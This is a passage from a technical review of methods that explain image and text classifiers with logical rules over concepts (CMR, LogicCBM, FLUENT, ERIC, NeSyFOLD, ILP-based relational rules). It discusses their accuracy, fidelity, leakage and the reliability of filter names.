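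The same paper tests whether the rules identify the concepts that matter by reversing concepts in order of relevance and measuring how quickly the model's confidence falls. Its table shows its method scoring best on two of the four datasets, though the paper claims three. A decision tree scored slightly better on XOR (0.339 against 0.344, where lower is better) and far better on the molecules (0.185 against 0.705).

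### Choosing from a list of rules

People can read the Deep Concept Reasoner's rules only after it has generated them. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR), which is designed so that people can check it before they use it. CMR learns a short list of conjunctions for each class, called the rulebook. A neural network called the selector takes the image and picks one rule, and CMR evaluates that rule on the predicted concepts.

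In each rule, every concept has one of three roles: positive, negative or irrelevant. Four concepts allow 3⁴ = 81 conjunctions, and 112 concepts allow about 10⁵³, far too many to score one by one. CMR instead learns a vector for each rule, and small networks convert the vector into a role for each concept separately.

Suppose the rulebook for the reed piper holds the adult rule and the juvenile rule:

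| Detected concepts | Adult rule | Juvenile rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey legs, no wing bars | true | false | depends on the selector |
| No grey legs, wing bars, streaked breast | false | true | depends on the selector |
| Grey legs and wing bars | false | false | always "other bird" |

Formal verification software can prove statements about such a rulebook that hold for every possible image. For example, it can prove that the model never assigns "reed piper" to a bird with both grey legs and wing bars, because both rules are false for that bird. It can't prove that the model always assigns "reed piper" to a bird with grey legs and no wing bars, because the selector might pick the juvenile rule. In general, a rulebook guarantees a rejection when all its rules are false, and it guarantees an acceptance only when all of them are true. These guarantees apply to the concepts as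 detected, so they don't cover a bird whose wing bars the detector misses.

Debot and colleagues prove that CMR can match the accuracy of any neural network whatever the concepts are, but the proof also shows its main weakness. Three rules are enough: an empty one that is always true, one that requires every concept to be present, and one that requires every concept to be absent. To accept an image, the selector picks the empty rule. To reject it, the selector picks whichever of the other two is false. The concepts then don't affect the answer, and Debot and colleagues concede that the selector has become a stand-in for the class.

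To discourage this, training also rewards rules that resemble the concept patterns of the images they apply to. The reward covers only images that belong to the class, so CMR can still reject a look-alike by picking a rule that has little to do with it. The selector seems to do a lot of the work in practice too. In the 2026 comparison by De Santis and colleagues, CMR was, like the linear mixture, over 20 points more accurate on the reduced AwA2 than the nine concepts alone allow. (With over 100 concepts, CMR and the Deep Concept Reasoner both failed badly in that comparison.)

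Experts can also edit the rulebook during training by adding a rule or forbidding a concept from appearing in one, which Debot and colleagues suggest as a way to remove biases. But forbidding "forest" only removes that concept from the rules. The selector still receives the whole photograph, so the trees in it can still affect which rule it chooses.

Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*, extended the rules to the concepts themselves. Their model predicts a few source concepts directly from the image and derives the others with rules it selects. For example, "pedestrian present" helps to determine "danger in front". Correcting one concept also updates the concepts that depend on it. Each concept has a learned priority, and its rules can use only concepts with a higher priority, which prevents circular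 definitions. How the model predicts the source concepts and chooses the rules remains opaque.

This version averages the truth values of its rules, weighted by the selector's probabilities. If the selector gives 0.4 to a rule that is false and 0.3 to each of two rules that are true, the result is 0.6 and the concept counts as present, even though the most probable rule is false. Showing a user only that rule would again give an explanation that doesn't match the decision.

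### Logic gates under a weighted sum

LogicCBM, by Vemuri and colleagues, puts logic gates between the concepts and the weighted sum, so it evaluates many small rules and adds up their weighted results. For CUB, it has 250 units, each taking two concepts and outputting the largest of 16 weighted gate results.

A unit can act as different gates for different inputs. For example, a unit might give AND a weight of 0.5 and OR a weight of 0.3. Leaving the other gates aside, AND has the highest value, 0.5, when both concepts are present. When only one is present, AND gives 0, so OR has the highest value, 0.3. The published rules show the gates with the highest weights for a class, but the decision depends on all 250 units. The explanation is therefore again a list of important items, with pairs of concepts in place of single ones.

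LogicCBM reached 81.1% accuracy on CUB, six points above the best linear bottleneck, but its lead over the best linear models was smaller on AwA2 (0.3 points) and CIFAR-100 (2.7 points). Stacking gates to form rules over more than two concepts lowered its CUB accuracy to 77.6% with two layers and 58.8% with three, though the layers were also smaller.

Some of the accuracy on CUB probably comes from leakage. Vemuri and colleagues gave the concept labels a weight of only 0.01 in training, and when they raised it to 1, accuracy fell to 41.9%. When they trained the gates directly on the annotated concepts, without an image network, accuracy was 64%. Predicted concepts gave 17 points more, although they should not be more informative than the true ones. The linear bottleneck had the same low weight, so its score may be inflated as well.

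The paper also reports that corrections help LogicCBM more. In one test on misclassified CUB photographs, the researchers replaced 4, 8 or 10 randomly chosen concepts with their true values in the other models, and half as many gate outputs in LogicCBM, since each gate has two concepts. LogicCBM recovered the largest share of the photographs. A second test corrects the most misleading gate, or the most misleading concepts in a linear model, and measures how much the probability of the true class rises:

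| Dataset | Linear bottleneck | LogicCBM |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| AwA2 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| SUN (scenes) | 0.25 | 0.62 |

These averages include only the images that the correction fixes, so a model could score well by improving a few images a lot. The correction also changes a gate's output but not the concepts. On CUB, 250 gates have 500 inputs for 312 concepts, so each concept feeds 1.6 gates on average, and any other gate that uses the concept still has the wrong value. An ornithologist who corrects "wing bars" would expect every gate that uses it to change, and neither test measures the effect of such a change.

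### A rule layer that doesn't decide

Yang (2025), in *CLMN*, applied the idea to text, rating restaurant reviews from concepts such as food, service and noise. The model has a rule layer inspired by the Deep Concept Reasoner, but Yang expected it to perform badly alone because it ignores everything in the review that the concepts don't capture. The final prediction therefore comes from a separate classifier that uses both the text features and the concept embeddings. The table gives accuracies in per cent:

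| Language model | Without concepts | Final prediction | Rule layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.5 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| RoBERTa | 71.2 | 71.6 | 64.7 |
| GPT-2 | 63.4 | 63.6 | 62.7 |
| LSTM | 47.5 | 47.2 | 38.1 |

The final prediction is about as accurate as the plain language model's, but it loses the main benefit of executing a rule, because the rule layer and the final classifier can disagree. Yang doesn't report how often they do. With BERT, their accuracies imply only that they disagree on between 4% and 65% of reviews.

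The rules may not depend much on the concepts either. When Yang trained BERT's rule layer without concept labels, concept accuracy fell from 86% to 26%, which is worse than guessing among the three possible values, but the rule layer's accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.3%. The layer's formula, as printed, also omits the concepts' degrees and combines only the outputs of the role and relevance networks. If the software follows that formula, the layer never evaluates a rule on the concepts.

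### Rules written by experts

*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) starts from rules that experts in some fields have already written, for example to tell groups of bees apart. Its framework, FLUENT, takes the outputs of an ordinary image classifier and separately trained concept detectors, and looks for the expert rule that best fits them. It assumes that every image satisfies exactly one rule.

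Classifier and detectors both make mistakes, so FLUENT first measures how often, using labelled images. The score of a rule r is then

w(r) = P(ℓ̂ | class of r) × Σ Π P(ĉᵢ | cᵢ) P(cᵢ)

Here ℓ̂ is the classifier's label, ĉᵢ is the output of detector i and cᵢ is the concept's true value. The product runs over the concepts that the rule mentions, and the sum runs over all combinations of their true values that satisfy the rule. Dividing each score by the total gives a confidence.

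In the earlier example of the shadowed reed piper, leaving juveniles aside, the classifier outputs "reed piper", and the detectors report grey legs and, wrongly, wing bars. Suppose the classifier outputs "reed piper" for 95% of reed pipers and 5% of other birds. Suppose also that the leg detector reports grey legs on 95% of birds that have them and 5% of those that don't, and that the wing-bar detector reports wing bars on 90% of birds that have them and 10% of those that don't. Finally, suppose half of all birds have grey legs and a fifth have wing bars.

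| Rule | Class | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey_legs ∧ ¬wing_bars | reed piper | 0.95 × (0.95 × 0.5) × (0.10 × 0.8) = 0.0361 | 87% |
| grey_legs ∧ wing_bars | other bird | 0.05 × (0.95 × 0.5) × (0.90 × 0.2) = 0.0043 | 10% |
| ¬grey_legs | other bird | 0.05 × (0.05 × 0.5) = 0.0013 | 3% |

FLUENT selects "grey legs and no wing bars" even though the wing-bar detector fired. The third rule doesn't mention wing bars, so its score leaves out that detector's output. Including it would multiply the rule's score by 0.26, the overall chance that the detector fires. Mirhaji and colleagues acknowledge that their method can favour short rules in this way.

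FLUENT also highlights each concept the rule requires, to show a user what the words mean. It blacks out one patch of the image at a time and marks the patch whose removal lowers the detector's score most. For a concept that must be absent, it highlights the concept in a similar image that contains it.

The tests covered 12 pretrained image networks on two datasets. One consists of synthetic images with 16 concepts and six rules for three classes. The other has photographs of three groups of bees, with four concepts and one rule per group. The table shows percentages for three of the networks:

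| Dataset | Network | Classifier correct | Concepts correct | Class of selected rule correct | Selected rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | ResNet-50 | 39.0 | 79.9 | 85.3 | 69.7 |
| Synthetic | ConvNeXt V2 | 99.3 | 93.3 | 99.7 | 93.7 |
| Synthetic | Swin | 99.0 | 95.2 | 99.0 | 94.7 |
| Bees | ResNet-50 | 91.2 | 85.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Bees | ConvNeXt V2 | 99.7 | 96.4 | 85.8 | 85.8 |
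| Bees | Swin | 99.7 | 97.7 | 98.2 | 98.2 |

On the synthetic images, the rules greatly improved on a ResNet classifier that was barely better than guessing. On the bees, the selected rule identified the right group less often than the classifier did with all 12 networks, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points. One likely reason is that the detectors' error rates came from curated pictures, whereas in a field photograph the legs may be hidden or the bee may carry no pollen. FLUENT then gives the detectors' outputs too much weight. With ConvNeXt V2, its average confidence on the bees was 97%, but it was right only 86% of the time. Even these results may be better than the method would achieve on new photographs, because the images used to estimate the classifier's and detectors' error rates included every bee photograph in the final test.

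FLUENT explains the image without access to how the classifier reached its label, so if the classifier had recognised the reed piper by the reeds behind it, the scores and the selected rule would be the same. Mirhaji and colleagues say that the rule does not reconstruct the classifier's reasoning. The rule can contradict the classifier's label, since FLUENT keeps that label whatever rule it selects. With ConvNeXt V2 on the bees, the two accuracies imply that at least 13.9% of photographs got a label for one group and a rule for another.

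## Extracting rules from an image network that is already trained

FLUENT fits expert rules to a classifier's label without using what happens inside the classifier. A network's owner sometimes can't rebuild it around named concepts, because the training data are gone or retraining costs too much, but can usually still record its internal activations while it processes images. Researchers have learned rules from such recordings by treating the network's filters as the concepts and naming them afterwards. They have also attached detectors for named parts to the network, so that the rules can describe how the parts are arranged.

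### Turning filters into conditions

A convolutional network consists largely of filters. Each filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image, or across the output of earlier filters, to map how strongly each place matches the filter's pattern. Filters in the early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and those in the last convolutional layer often respond to objects or parts of objects. VGG16, an older network that many of these experiments use, has 512 filters in that layer.

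*ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) uses these filters as conditions in rules. It runs the training images through the network and, for each filter and image, adds up the absolute values in the filter's map. A filter counts as active on an image if this sum exceeds the filter's average over the training images. Each image then becomes a row in a table that records which filters are active and which class the network assigned. A decision tree learns to predict the class from this table by splitting the images on one filter at a time, and each path through the tree becomes a conjunction. A person names a filter only after this step, by looking at the ten images on which it responds most strongly.

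The networks in their experiments distinguished three kinds of road scene. Two of the rules for one network are, with the names filled in:

crowd ∧ ¬grass → street

¬tree_trunks ∧ ¬tree_tops ∧ ¬other_trees ∧ grass → desert_road

These rules are reasonable for telling streets, forest roads and desert roads apart, which is all the network had to do. They would not work as general definitions, since a meadow also has grass and no trees. The rules also reproduce some of the network's mistakes. For example, both the network and the second rule classified a forest road with grass and only a few trees as a desert road.

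For this network, the rules classified 90.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 94.7% for the network itself. The 25 rules contained 127 literals in total and used only 33 of the 512 filters. Across the ten combinations of scenes that Townsend and colleagues tried, the loss of accuracy ranged from 0.1 to 21.3 percentage points. Deeper trees were more accurate but produced more literals. The researchers also tried to explain each layer's filters in terms of the previous layer's filters, going back as far as the eighth of the 13 convolutional layers. Accuracy fell as they added layers, and the number of literals grew exponentially.

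Adding up the values in a filter's map discards where in the image the filter responded. A rule over filters can therefore require that an image contain both a crowd and a tree, but it cannot require that the crowd be under the tree.

### Default rules with exceptions

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, kept the general procedure but changed the cut-off and the way of learning the rules. A filter now counts as active if the strength of its response exceeds

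θ = 0.6 × average + 0.7 × standard deviation

where both are taken over the training images. Suppose a filter's strengths on five images are 1, 2, 3, 7 and 17. The average is 6 and the standard deviation is about 5.9, so θ is about 7.7 and the filter is active only on the last image. With the average as the cut-off, it would also be active on the fourth. For a filter whose response varies little from image to image, the new cut-off is the lower of the two.

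The rules come from an algorithm called FOLD-SE-M, which writes each one as a default with exceptions, as in "birds fly unless they are penguins". For the adult reed piper, such a rule is:

reed_piper(X) ← grey_legs(X) ∧ not ab1(X)

ab1(X) ← wing_bars(X)

The name ab1 stands for "abnormal condition 1". A bird with grey legs is a reed piper by default, unless it has wing bars.

FOLD-SE-M learns the default part of a rule first. Suppose 1,000 photographs include 97 adult reed pipers with grey legs and no wing bars, 3 juveniles, and 60 other birds with both grey legs and wing bars. The algorithm looks for literals that cover many reed pipers and few other birds. "Grey legs" covers 97 reed pipers and 60 others, or 0.62 false positives per true positive. If the user allows a ratio of up to 0.7, the default part is finished. The algorithm then calls itself with the roles swapped, looking for literals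 that cover the 60 other birds but not the 97 reed pipers, and finds "wing bars". The user also sets the smallest number of training images that a rule may cover. If that number is five, the three juveniles get no rule.

In these rules, "not" is weaker than ¬. ¬wing_bars is true only if the bird has no wing bars, while "not wing_bars" is true whenever the program can't prove that it has them. Logicians call this second kind of negation "negation as failure". If a photograph shows the grey legs but hides the wings, the program can prove neither wing_bars nor ¬wing_bars. A rule that requires ¬wing_bars then doesn't apply, but the default rule still concludes "reed piper". The program withdraws that conclusion if someone adds the fact that the bird has wing bars, whereas in classical logic a new fact never overturns an earlier conclusion.

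In NeSyFOLD, every filter ends up either active or inactive, so both kinds of negation would give the same predictions. But as with other concept detectors, "not bed" in a rule means only that no bed was detected.

Padalkar and colleagues also automated the naming. Their procedure uses images in which people have labelled the object each pixel belongs to. For each filter in a rule, it takes the ten images with the strongest response, keeps the region where the filter responds, and computes what share of that region each object fills. If cabinets score 0.5, a door 0.4 and a drawer 0.1, and the user accepts every object within 0.1 of the top score, the procedure names the filter "cabinets1_door1". The score favours large objects because it divides only by the size of the filter's region. A filter that responds to taps could easily be named after the sink or wall around them.

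### Accuracy, fidelity and length

Padalkar and colleagues removed the layers after the last convolutional layer and used the rules to make the prediction. Fidelity here is the share of images for which the resulting classifier and the complete network make the same prediction. They tested this classifier on photographs of rooms and roads and on German traffic signs. The last three columns show the results after they retrained the network to use fewer filters per class. All values except the numbers of literals are percentages.

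| Task | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Literals | Rule accuracy, sparse | Fidelity, sparse | Literals, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97 | 92 | 93 | 28 | 92 | 93 | 12 |
| 3 kinds of room | 94 | 84 | 85 | 49 | 86 | 87 | 16 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 96 | 92 | 94 | 26 | 91 | 92 | 7 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 89 | 79 | 83 | 60 | 78 | 82 | 23 |
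| 5 kinds of room | 85 | 64 | 67 | 131 | 67 | 70 | 30 |
| 10 kinds of room | 70 | 42 | 46 | 131 | 44 | 49 | 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98 | 75 | 75 | 418 | 85 | 85 | 99 |

The rules are a fair summary of the network when there are only two or three classes. With ten kinds of room, their predictions differ from the network's on more than half of the images, so they reveal little about how it classifies images. Padalkar and colleagues attribute the decline to rounding, which loses more information as more filters have to represent more classes.

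NeSyFOLD's rule sets are shorter than ERIC's, with an average of 120 literals against 211, and slightly more accurate, at 75% against 72%. On the five tasks for which ERIC's developers had published a fidelity, NeSyFOLD averages 73% and ERIC 70%. NeSyFOLD's overall average of 78% is not comparable with ERIC's 70% because it includes other tasks. ERIC's code is proprietary, so Padalkar and colleagues took its results from earlier papers, and the two methods therefore did not explain the same trained networks.

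The retraining method, Elite BackProp, chooses a few "elite" filters for each class. It rewards them for responding to that class and penalises the others. With 5 elite filters per class, or 20 on the two largest tasks, the average rule set shrank from 120 to 36 literals, while average accuracy and fidelity rose by two to three points. The largest gain was on the traffic signs, but results there varied by about 13 points between runs.

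Only owners who can retrain the network can use this method. Even then, the shorter rules describe the retrained network, which may decide differently from the original. Padalkar and colleagues give only one accuracy per task for the image network, so it is unclear whether making the filters sparse lowered accuracy. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024) instead groups filters with similar maps before converting their outputs to true or false. *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (2025), by Padalkar, Lee and colleagues, changes the training again, adding a penalty that makes the filters' outputs nearly binary before any rounding.

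### The extension to vision transformers

Vision transformers have replaced convolutional networks in much of the field. They cut an image into patches and compute each patch's representation from all the others, which can spread information about one object over many numbers. They have no obvious counterpart to a convolutional filter that responds to beds. Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, therefore replaced the network's last layer with 128 new units and trained the network with three objectives. The first makes the units' outputs similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes, the second pushes every output towards 0 or 1, and the third keeps most outputs at 0. FOLD-SE-M then learns rules from the rounded outputs.

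On the same seven tasks, these rules classified an average of 98% of images correctly, compared with 93% for an ordinary vision transformer, and they needed only about 12 literals. With ten kinds of room, the rules reached 94% and the transformer 76%. Rules rarely beat the network they replace, and the new training objectives are the likely reason they did here. Padalkar and Gupta do not report fidelity. The modified network has lost its original classifying layer, so it produces no classifications to compare with those of the rules.

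The rule sets are so short partly because the units do most of the classifying. For the 43 traffic signs there are 43 rules over about 44 different units. Padalkar and Gupta deliberately encourage each unit to be active mainly for one class, and a rule then does little more than pass on one unit's answer. The rules for three kinds of room are:

bedroom(X) ← bed1(X)

bathroom(X) ← not water_cooler1_tray1_refrigerator1_range1(X)

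kitchen(X) ← refrigerator2(X)

The rules form an ordered list, as in NeSyFOLD, and the first one that applies decides the class. The second rule can apply only when the "bed" unit is inactive, and the third only when the kitchen unit in the second rule is active. These conditions aren't written in the rules themselves, so a reader who takes a rule out of the list loses them. Read alone, the second rule would classify every street and forest as a bathroom.

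### Which layers short rules can describe

NeSyFOLD's rules replace only the end of the network, and ERIC's became unwieldy as they covered earlier layers. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) tested each layer separately, using rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions".

To explain one unit, their method first turns the unit and its inputs into true-or-false conditions. It picks the unit's cut-off to be as informative as possible about the network's final answer, and each input's cut-off to be as informative as possible about the unit. If an input has a negative weight, the method negates its condition. It then sorts the inputs by the size of their weights and tries every value of M on the first one, the first two, and so on. For n inputs this means on the order of n² rules, rather than a number that grows exponentially.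 The best rule has the lowest value of

error + β × complexity

where the error is the share of cases in which the rule and the unit disagree, and β sets the price of a complicated rule. Complexity depends on the number of literals that the rule would have as an OR of ANDs. For example, "at least 2 of a, b and ¬c" is

(a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ ¬c) ∨ (b ∧ ¬c)

with six literals. The measure is the logarithm of this number divided by the logarithm of the largest number possible. Six is the maximum for three inputs, so the complexity is 1. The plain conjunction a ∧ b ∧ ¬c has three literals and a complexity of log 3 / log 6 = 0.61.

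For one unit in the first layer of a network that classifies pictures of clothing, a 5-of-13 rule was wrong in 2.5% of cases, a 3-of-4 rule in 4.3%, and a single condition in 13%. (The printed values are 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but the accuracies elsewhere in the paper indicate that they are fractions.)

Only the last layer had rules that were both short and accurate. With a small penalty on complexity, these rules agreed with the units on 98.7% of cases for handwritten digits, 98.8% for clothing and 99.9% for faces. Like the fidelity on CUB, these figures call for caution, because a rule that never predicts "seven" is already right on about 90% of the digits.

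In the hidden layers of the digit networks, even complicated rules left substantial errors. The second-to-last layer was the worst. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that many of its inputs individually matter too little to be included in a rule but together have a large effect. They conclude that rule extraction may be impossible as a general method for explaining a network's internal logic. Better rules might exist, since they searched only M-of-N rules and considered inputs only in the order of their weights. But they tested each rule on inputs computed by the real network, so their results don't include the errors that early layers would pass to later ones in a chain of rules from the pixels to the class.

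The results for the last layer also have an exception, a digit network whose first three layers were trained as an autoencoder, to reproduce the input, before the network learned any classes. According to the results section, no rule of any complexity was accurate for this network's last layer, although the abstract includes it among the networks whose last layer has accurate short rules. How well rules can describe even the last layer therefore seems to depend on how the earlier layers were trained.

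### Rules for a network with a thousand classes

Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, extracted rules from ResNet-50, a convolutional network that assigns photographs from the ImageNet collection to 1,000 classes. They did not retrain it. The network computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features in its last hidden layer. For each class, Geng and colleagues take the 15 features whose weight times activation is largest on average over images of the class. They choose each feature's cut-off t to maximise

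purity(t) = share of the class's images with activation at or above t + share of other images with activation below t

The purity is 1 for a cut-off that doesn't separate the class at all and 2 for a perfect one. For example, if 80% of church images reach the cut-off and 90% of other images stay below it, the purity is 1.7. The method then records every combination of the 15 conditions found in the class's images and joins these combinations with OR, similar to how Barbiero and colleagues build a formula from an empirical truth table.

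The rules classified 71.27% of images correctly, compared with 76.13% for the network. This is a small loss for so many classes, but the rules are far too long to read. Each class has 236 conjunctions on average, each with 15 literals, or about 3,500 literals per class and 3.5 million in total. Geng and colleagues measure both accuracies against the true labels and do not report fidelity, so the rules' predictions may differ from the network's on more images than the five-point difference in accuracy suggests.

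The method lost more accuracy on a fully connected network for handwritten digits. Its rules reached 89.4% accuracy on test images, compared with 97.6% for the network, and used over 1,600 conjunctions per class. The rules assign a digit only if the image fits a pattern for that digit and for no other. When several digits fit, the program reports all the matches and leaves the choice to a person, which the researchers reasonably consider safer than a forced guess.

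To name a feature of ResNet-50, Geng and colleagues enlarge the feature's activation map to the size of the image, cover the region where the feature responds, and run the network again. If the activation falls below the cut-off, the feature needed that region to respond. People then look for what such regions have in common across many images. Covering regions gives stronger evidence than collecting images with strong responses, because it shows which part of an image the response depends on.

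With these names, Geng and colleagues give two short rules:

nose ∧ ears ∧ legs → English_springer

tires ∧ truck_body ∧ truck_head → garbage_truck

The first rule holds for all 892 images of English springers that Geng and colleagues checked, and the second for 779 of 904 images of garbage trucks. But every breed of dog has a nose, ears and legs, and ImageNet contains over a hundred breeds. If the first rule separates springers from the rest, its features must respond to how a springer's nose or ears look, which isn't described in the features' names. The researchers don't report how many other dogs satisfy the rule.

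### Learning rules about the arrangement of parts

None of these rules can require the eyes to be above the mouth. That condition needs a first-order rule with several variables, one for the image and one for each part. Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns such rules from positive examples, negative examples and a list of facts about each example.

Suppose a network separates faces from scrambled faces, and detectors have found these parts in four images:

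| Image | Network's decision | Parts from top to bottom |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | face | eye, nose, mouth |
| F2 | face | eye, mouth |
| F3 | not a face | mouth, eye, nose |
| F4 | not a face | nose, mouth, eye |

In F2 the detector has missed the nose. Aleph, the ILP program that Rabold and colleagues used, starts by choosing one positive example, say F1, and writes down everything that is true of it. An image is a face if it contains an eye, a nose and a mouth, with the eye above the nose, the nose above the mouth and the eye above the mouth. This first clause is too specific, because it excludes F2. Aleph therefore searches for a subset of the conditions that covers more faces but still excludes the scrambled ones. Six conditions have 2⁶ = 64 subsets, and four of them show how the search works:

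| Conditions kept | Faces covered | Scrambled faces covered |
|---|---|---|
| all six | F1 | none |
| eye, mouth | F1, F2 | F3, F4 |
| eye, nose, eye above nose | F1 | F3 |
| eye, mouth, eye above mouth | F1, F2 | none |

The last subset gives the rule

face(F) ← contains(F, A) ∧ eye(A) ∧ contains(F, B) ∧ mouth(B) ∧ above(A, B)

Aleph removes the faces that the rule covers and starts again with any that remain. In this case none do.

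Suppose a fifth image, F5, is a scrambled face with the nose at the top, then the eye, then the mouth. The rule wrongly covers F5 because the eye is still above the mouth. Adding "eye above nose" would exclude F5, but it would also exclude F2, which has no detected nose. Every fact about F2's parts also holds for F5, so no combination of these conditions can cover F2 without also covering F5. Because F2's nose was missed, the program must either wrongly cover F5 or leave F2 uncovered.

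### Locating the parts inside the network

Rabold and colleagues get the facts from the network's activations. For each concept, they train a linear detector that works at every position of a convolutional layer's output and marks where the concept appears. This requires images in which people have outlined the concept, but it leaves the network unchanged. Repeated training gave noticeably different detectors for the same concept, so they average several.

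The method keeps only the largest connected region of each concept's marked area and uses the center of that region's bounding box as the part's position. This removes stray detections but may also remove real parts. If the eyes appear as two separate regions, only one is included in the facts. A picture with the other eye on the chin could then have the same facts as a proper face.

The program computes four relations from the positions: above, below, left of and right of. Part A is above part B if it is higher and the horizontal distance between them is at most twice the vertical distance. A part 30 pixels to the right of another and 20 pixels higher therefore counts as both above and right of it, but a part 50 pixels to the right and 20 pixels higher counts only as right of it.

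The positive examples for Aleph are images the network accepted, and the negative ones are images it rejected, so the learned rule describes the network's decisions. Rabold and colleagues look for examples close to the network's decision boundary to make this description more precise.

They tested the method on collages that they call the Picasso dataset. Each collage has eyes, a nose and a mouth pasted onto a face, either in the proper places or mixed up. The parts in both groups come from the same photographs, which makes it harder for a network to tell the groups apart by a side effect of the pasting. Three kinds of convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet and adapted to the collages, each classified over 99% of the test images correctly. This experiment produced the rule from the first section, in which a nose is above a mouth and some other part is above the nose.

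In 2024, Finzel, Rabold, Schmid and colleagues presented CoReX, a related method that also uses ILP to learn relational rules. It masks concepts in the network's decision process to check whether the network depends on them. Relations are harder to check because there is no single filter for a relation such as "above" that could be switched off. CoReX instead constrains relations in the learned rules, which shows how much the rules depend on a relation but not whether the network does.

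The Picasso collages give more direct evidence because the two groups differ only in how the parts are arranged. The networks separated the groups almost perfectly, so they must have used the arrangement in some form, unless the pasting left traces after all. But they may not have used the particular relations in the extracted rule. A network that only checked for a mouth in the lower third of the picture could reject many of the same collages.

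### When a filter's name is wrong

FOLD-SE-M and ERIC's decision tree receive only a table of true and false values, and the concept names are added afterwards. Swapping the names "bed" and "sink" in a finished rule set would not change its predictions, accuracy or fidelity, so high accuracy or fidelity is not evidence that the names are right.

Extraction experiments give mixed evidence that the filters of convolutional networks are natural detectors of local visual concepts, as the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes them. One filter in ERIC's desert-road rule was named "other trees" only for lack of a better name. The images that activated it most strongly had something in the centre: a car in two, a lake in another and planks of wood in another. In the three-rule classifier for rooms, the "bed" unit responds to beds, but Padalkar and Gupta found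 that the two units in the other rules respond to mixed features. The rule set still classifies 99% of images correctly.

Geng and colleagues describe one ResNet-50 feature in two incompatible ways. When comparing churches and garbage trucks, they say it responds to the surroundings, such as the sky behind a church or the road and lawn around a truck. Later, they say it reliably detects the bodies of garbage trucks. If the first description is right, "truck_body" in the garbage-truck rule may mean "street".

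Naming a filter based on the images that activate it most strongly is especially risky. If a filter is active on 2,000 training images, the top ten are half a per cent of them. The filter could respond to bathtubs in those ten and to white tiles in most of the others, where its activation is weaker but still above the cut-off. The rule treats all 2,000 images the same because it only uses whether the activation is above the cut-off.

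Padalkar and colleagues checked the filters' names by hand on test images that the rules had classified correctly. They counted a name as right if at least one of its objects was visible in the region where the filter responded. The share of right names necessarily rose when they allowed more objects per name, because a longer list is more likely to include a visible object. Names for filters from the sparse networks were shorter and more often right, which supports the claim that these filters are more specific. But the check left out the images that the rules misclassified, where a misnamed filter would be most likely to show up.

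According to *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), systems with logic built in from the start also often predict accurately with detectors that mix unrelated concepts, because training on class labels alone doesn't tie a detector to its intended meaning.

Rabold and colleagues are less exposed to this problem because they train each detector on outlined examples of the concept. Even so, a "mouth" detector might respond mainly to the chin. Since the chin is also below the eyes, a rule that requires the eyes to be above the mouth would still classify ordinary faces correctly. The mistake would show only in pictures such as the Picasso collages, where the mouth moves and the chin stays in place.

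## Measuring how much of a classifier's behaviour the rules account for

Scores can measure how often a rule reproduces the classifier's decisions, how many images it applies to and how long it is, but they can't confirm that its concepts have the right names. Papers often report only one or two of these scores, and a useless rule can do well on some of them.

### One rule and its scores

Suppose a classifier labels 200 of 1,000 photographs "warbler", and an extraction method produces this rule:

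thin_bill ∧ yellow_breast ∧ ¬red_crown → warbler

The rule fires on 150 photographs, meaning that its condition holds there, and the classifier labels 140 of them "warbler". An ornithologist who checks every photograph finds 170 real warblers:

| Classifier's label | Does the rule fire? | Photographs | Real warblers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| warbler | yes | 140 | 135 |
| warbler | no | 60 | 25 |
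| other bird | yes | 10 | 5 |
| other bird | no | 790 | 5 |

If not firing counts as the answer "other bird", the main measures are:

| Measure | Definition | This rule | A rule that never fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of photographs on which the rule gives the true label | 960/1,000 = 96% | 83% |
| Fidelity | Share on which the rule gives the classifier's label | 930/1,000 = 93% | 80% |
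| Precision | Share of the photographs where the rule fires that the classifier labels "warbler" | 140/150 = 93% | undefined |
| Recall | Share of the classifier's "warblers" on which the rule fires | 140/200 = 70% | 0% |

The classifier is 95% accurate, so the rule identifies warblers slightly better than the classifier it is supposed to explain. A birdwatcher might therefore prefer the rule. But the rule repeats only 10 of the classifier's 50 mistakes, so an engineer looking for the cause of those mistakes would learn little from it.

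Accuracy alone doesn't determine fidelity. The ImageNet rules of Geng and colleagues were only five percentage points less accurate than the network. But the two could agree on as few as 47% of images if their correct answers overlapped as little as possible, or as many as 95% if their correct answers overlapped as much as possible and they made the same mistakes.

High precision supports the rule "if the condition holds, the classifier predicts warbler", and high recall supports the converse. The warbler rule does well as a one-way rule, but with a double arrow it would be wrong for 60 of the 200 images the classifier labels as warblers.

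### The rule that never fires

The classifier labels 800 of the 1,000 photographs "other bird", so a rule that never fires has a fidelity of 80%. The warbler rule's 93% is therefore less impressive than it looks. The warbler rule differs from the classifier on 70 photographs, compared with 200 for the rule that never fires, so it removes 65% of the mismatches.

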